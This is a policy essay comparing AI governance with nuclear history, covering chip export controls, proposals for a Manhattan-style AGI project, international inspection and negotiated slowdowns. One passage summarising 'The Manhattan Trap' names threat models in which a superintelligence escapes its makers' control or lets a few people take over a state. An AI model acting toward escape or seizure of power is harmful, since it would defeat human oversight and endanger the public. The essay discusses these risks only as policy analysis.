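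Under current policy, a Chinese company can apply to buy H200s and keep them in China, but a Malaysian company now needs a licence to get the chips for a large rental to that same company. This is odd, since the owner can switch off rented chips, which arguably makes them the safer export. On the other hand, renting had let Chinese companies avoid the controls almost completely, and it's hard for an inspector to tell who is using a chip. The new rule also formally removes a control on exporting model weights, part of a Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced, so American export law restricts the hardware more than the software that runs on it.

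### Have the controls worked?

Smugglers have moved far more chips than licensed exporters have. The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to the news summary *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. By comparison, Kessler estimated in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis's figure may be too high, but even a quarter of it would be a serious leak. Members of Congress are now asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips that may have leaked through Singapore, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

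The evidence about the controls' effect on Chinese AI is indirect, because nobody can observe how it would have developed since 2022 without them. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in 2026 because it lacked computing capacity. Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of controls.

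The controls therefore seem to have reduced the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. That reduction still matters if power depends on having millions of AI workers. It is much less useful for preventing China from getting a dangerous capability, since one good model is enough to provide it.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US chip export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50. He argued that the controls backfire because they give Huawei customers it couldn't have won in open competition, and those customers' money pays for better Huawei chips. Developers in other countries may then start writing their software for Chinese hardware, and the United States would lose influence as well as sales.

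China was already trying to replace foreign chips, however. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. And its companies wouldn't pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if Huawei could supply enough good ones. Huang's argument is stronger as a prediction about the next decade, because Beijing's coolness towards the H200 suggests that customers who have been cut off once don't want to depend on the same supplier again. But if China intends to replace Nvidia anyway, Huang's remedy of selling it H200s won't keep it dependent for long, and will give it more computing power in the meantime.

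Controls can provide a delay of a few years, and their value depends on what governments do with that time. They also need enforcement, but the head of the bureau that enforces them reportedly hurried approvals for China. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau, wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

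### A new Manhattan Project

The US-China commission's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first has not become law. The government's existing program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI can help with problems such as fusion power and new materials. Its aims include making American research more productive. Genesis is closer to a very large computing service for scientists than to Los Alamos, which existed to produce one device.

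A government programme like the one the commission wanted would have some advantages. It could protect model weights better than companies do, and it would end the race between American companies by putting their best researchers on one team. If anyone is going to build superintelligence, voters might also prefer that elected officials control it rather than executives.

The government doesn't have a financial advantage in AI. The Manhattan Project cost about 35 billion dollars in today's money, while Ferguson mentions forecasts that AI investment could reach 9 trillion dollars over five years. Only a government would have paid for a plant like Oak Ridge in 1942, but the government is now one of the few parties involved in AI that spends too little. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of 10 million dollars, which Ferguson notes is less than a senior researcher at a top company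 can earn.

Gibbons lists the Manhattan Project framing among the nuclear analogies that are steering AI policy off course, and argues that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme tends to use up both. It also assumes a clearly defined goal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew what he had to deliver, and everyone would know whether it had worked. There is no agreement on what would count as AGI, and the commission's own definition is muddled.

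The Manhattan Project also shows the danger of racing a rival that isn't competing. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. In 1942, Germany gave up trying to build one quickly, and by the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that it was nowhere near success. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had its own momentum and new reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and worries about the Soviet Union. An American programme to beat China to superintelligence might be just as hard to stop if it turned out that China wasn't trying.

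Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) takes this criticism further. If superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others, then rivals have good reason to attack a project that is about to succeed. A system that powerful may also be impossible for its makers to control, or a few of them may use it to take over their own country. The belief that makes the race seem necessary therefore also implies that winning it would be dangerous. A defender of the project could answer that someone will win anyway, but that is a good answer only if nobody can persuade or force the other side to stop.

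### Why rivals distrust a freeze

Bernard Baruch presented his plan for international control to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. On 1 July, while the talks were under way, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships in the Pacific.

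The two plans mainly differed over who would go first. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building some. Each government asked the other to give up its main advantage and trust that the rest of the plan would be carried out. Even if the United States had kept every promise, it would still have known how to make a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have agreed not to learn.

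A freeze on AI would have the same problem. If a treaty banned training runs larger than any so far, American companies would keep the best models, most of the chips and everything they had learned, while Chinese companies would give up their chance to catch up. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. The superpowers had such an idea about nuclear weapons by 1968, when each could destroy the other.

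### Haves and have-nots

The Nonproliferation Treaty got around this by openly treating states differently and offering benefits to those that went without nuclear weapons. Hatz describes an AI version, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024). Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold chips and other essentials from countries that stayed out.

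Countries have objected to this kind of ranking before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave 18 close allies almost unlimited access to advanced chips and capped imports for most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. If Poland, a NATO member, resented being put in the lower group, Indonesia and Brazil are unlikely to welcome their place on the new list of countries where chips might be diverted.

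India refused to join the Nonproliferation Treaty, and one of its ministers called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". On AI, it has mostly asked for access. Wider access was one of the main themes of the global AI summit it hosted in February 2026. The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, China and Russia, called in 2025 for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

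China's proposals appeal to these countries. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to host the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The accompanying action plan calls for shared infrastructure, open-source models, help for poorer countries and common safety standards, but not for a limit on how capable models may become. The lack of a limit suits China because it is behind, whereas the United States benefited from proposing one in 1946, when it led in nuclear weapons. Most states outside both camps worry more about going without AI than about superintelligence, so few would support a treaty that offered them only restrictions.

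### What would inspectors inspect?

An agency like the IAEA needs something it can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can tell two AI models apart in this way. Researchers can partly examine a model's inner workings, but Fujimoto and Benz don't think the results would convince every expert, let alone a hostile government.

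Inspectors could count chips instead, and check how their owners use them. But a cap on compute would have to keep falling. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, the cap would have to fall to an eighth of today's safe level within three years, and the agency would have to inspect ever smaller data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that someone could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agency could therefore delay superintelligence, perhaps for a long time, but it would not have the lasting control that the IAEA has over uranium.

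For now, Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting limits. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, so a much harder treaty seems unlikely now. But narrow promises are possible. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

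### Slowing down by agreement

In 2026 many people in the AI industry began asking for a slower pace. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

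In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use rules to keep out competitors. Such rules would probably be easier for Anthropic to follow than for a start-up, but Anthropic's largest rivals would have the same advantage, and the rules would also slow Anthropic down.

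Amodei's plan gives a rough idea of how much delay a lead allows. Raschka's December estimate put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind the public frontier. If that is the true gap, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most of it. If the gap is eight to ten months, as tests with private questions suggest, the United States could wait that long perhaps three times before losing its lead. It couldn't wait that long with every new generation of models and stay ahead unless China waited too.

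The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 is a better precedent for this than the Baruch Plan. That November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and few ways to detect small underground tests, but all three kept to the arrangement for almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing, and within about two months it had set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever. It had evidently been preparing during the pause. American officials remembered this for years, but the pause had prevented many tests, and the three countries signed a partial ban in 1963.

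A pause in AI would be harder to verify than nuclear disarmament and easier to prepare to break in secret, since a company could stop training while still collecting chips and improving its methods. But neither side would have to disarm first, and if one side cheated during a short pause and was caught, the other would lose a few months of progress rather than its whole position.

States can also help each other with safety without agreeing to any limits. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to methods for keeping AI under control, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Jeffrey Ding, whose study Hatz reviews, cautions that each side has to reveal more to share more complicated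 safety technology. A government could safely publish a better test for deception in AI models, but it would hesitate to show how it protects its most advanced model.

### Which policies need the analogy?

The policies rely on the nuclear comparison to very different degrees.

| Policy | What has to be true for it to make sense | Does it need AI to be like the bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| A coalition that wins for good | A lead can last and become decisive | Yes |
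| Chip export controls | More compute gives a rival more military power, and few countries can supply it | No |
| A Manhattan-style race to AGI | There is a recognisable finish line, and a rival is heading for it | Yes |
| An agency like the IAEA | Danger depends on something scarce that inspectors can count | Yes, in that respect |
| A negotiated slowdown | Both sides fear the same outcome and can detect most cheating | No |
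| Sharing safety research | No state wants a rival to lose control of its AI | No |

The case for a Manhattan-style project depends most on the analogy, because without a finish line, a government that spends everything on arriving first cannot know when to stop. The case for the coalition depends on it almost as much in Amodei's original version, where superiority eventually persuades the other side to give up. Democracies that only wanted to buy each other's chips, share intelligence and avoid depending on China would not need the analogy, since they could cooperate for the same reasons they cooperate on steel or aircraft.

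Controls on chips are much easier to defend without the comparison. Western countries restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War, and they could justify this on the grounds that computers would help the Soviet armed forces, without likening a computer to a bomb. Thinking of chips as plutonium can make the policy worse, because it suggests that any leak is a disaster and that a complete ban would bring safety. A government that thinks of chips as machine tools will expect leaks, compare the delay the controls achieve with the money they cost, and revise the rules as that balance changes.

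The comparison only partly supports international control. Inspection could provide lasting security only if AI required something inspectors could track, as nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, and chips fill that role only temporarily. The case for slowing down together requires only that Washington and Beijing both prefer a delay of a few months to losing control of AI. If both came to believe that was the choice, they could begin with an informal pause like the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing.
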